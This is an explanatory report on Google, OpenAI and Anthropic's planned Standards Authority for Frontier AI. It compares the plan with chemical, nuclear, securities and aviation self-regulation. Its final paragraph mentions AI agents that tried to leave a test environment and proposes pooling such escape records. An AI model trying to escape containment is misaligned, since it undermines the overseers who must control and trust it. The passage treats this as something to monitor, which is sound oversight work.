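Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go further than the accord by creating a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies based the plan on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

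The companies first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided it but did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies went on alone. Most of these details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan had not verified them independently.

Reports conflict on whether the Authority has launched, but the first-hand evidence supports only a plan. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI said on 15 September that the three companies were working on it. The Information then reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Authority should therefore count as planned until one of the three announces that it has opened.

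The White House accord's signatories are to hire auditors by 31 December, but the Authority may not exist by then to certify them. If the Authority later rejected an auditor OpenAI had already hired, OpenAI would have to accept an embarrassing decision from a body it helped create and probably helps pay for.

### What similar bodies achieved elsewhere

Other industries have tried both weak and strong versions of this design. All four comparisons below are analogies.

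| Body | Who checks | Cost of breaking the rules | Can a company stay outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, 1990s) | Mainly the members themselves | Almost none | Yes |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Visiting teams of specialists and staff from other plants | Pressure from other chief executives, and dearer insurance | Not in practice |
| FINRA (securities) | Its own examiners, with a federal agency above them | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not if it deals with the public as a broker |
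| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Airlines, unions, manufacturers and the regulator, using shared data | None from the team, but the regulator can make rules and ground aircraft | Yes, but it must still obey the regulator |
| Planned AI authority | Auditors that it certifies | Not set out | Yes |

### Chemicals

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members then reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of production.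 They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

The study doesn't prove that the lack of sanctions was the reason, because there was no similar programme with sanctions for comparison. Companies also chose whether to join, and heavier polluters were more likely to do so. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. One possible explanation is that membership protected a company's reputation and reduced the pressure to change.

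The failure of Responsible Care is a reason to worry about the White House accord, which also relies on promises without penalties. The accord does add external auditors, which the chemical programme did not require in the period King and Lenox studied. But pollution is much easier to measure than AI risk, so an equally plain failure among AI developers might go unnoticed.

### Nuclear power

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An accident at one plant could turn the public against every nuclear company, so each had a strong interest in the safety of the others' plants. INPO's teams inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives of other companies do, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

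At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's private criticism had much more effect once the federal regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the regulator shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board of directors, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

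US reactors improved from about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. But output measures reliability more directly than safety, and no study could compare American plants with and without INPO, because all of them belonged. The regulator also became stricter after 1979. Late in this period, some states opened their electricity markets and a few companies bought up many reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012) associate those two changes alone with a 10% rise in operating performance.

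For most of INPO's early history, nuclear companies were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, compete for the same users, but they share the risk that a disaster caused by one developer would lead to strict rules for all of them. Insurance could also give developers a reason to keep their commitments, if insurers charged more to those that the new Authority rated badly.

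### Brokers

Federal law and supervision both support and limit FINRA's power to punish its members. Congress generally requires US firms that act as brokers for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion ends that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can review its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, at an early stage of a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

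*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to follow US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many found work at another firm in the industry. Serious penalties and a public register did not stop firms from hiring offenders. The figures can't establish whether FINRA reduces misconduct, because they don't show how much there would have been without it.

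The Authority would be organized like FINRA but lack its legal foundation. If it expelled Google, Google could still sell Gemini. Expulsion would matter more if the US government, hospitals or insurers accepted only models from members in good standing, but such a rule could shut out smaller developers that had done nothing wrong. FINRA examiners also usually work from records of trades and customers' complaints, while AI evaluators may have to judge a model's abilities before they have harmed anyone.

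### Aviation

The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s, relies less on punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, leads it jointly with an industry representative. Airlines, manufacturers and unions for pilots and air traffic controllers also take part. Working groups trace the events that led to accidents and rank possible remedies by how much risk each would remove and how practical it is. Members choose remedies by consensus, carry them out voluntarily and track the results.

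Since 2007 the team has also had access to a programme that combines flight data and confidential reports from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, so an airline can compare itself with the industry without showing its records to competitors. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and the team can act on them before anyone dies.

The team set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the FAA reports that it fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the team along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. A single before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects, particularly because fatal crashes were already so rare that a few could change the rate considerably. Some of the team's remedies also became regulations, so the regulator's power to compel accounts for part of the success.

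The figure covers US airlines and ends in 2008. Ten years later, faulty flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, a new model that the FAA had certified, contributed to crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people. A team that learns mainly from past flights can easily miss a danger in a new design, and AI developers release new designs every few months.

AI developers could copy the data programme first. They could send a neutral body their records of agents that tried to leave a test environment, and that body would tell each developer how its rate compared with the others'. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as an attempted escape, whereas airlines agree fairly well on what counts as flying too close to the ground. Each developer would also need to report how many hours its agents had run, because otherwise the one whose agents ran the most would look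 the most dangerous.
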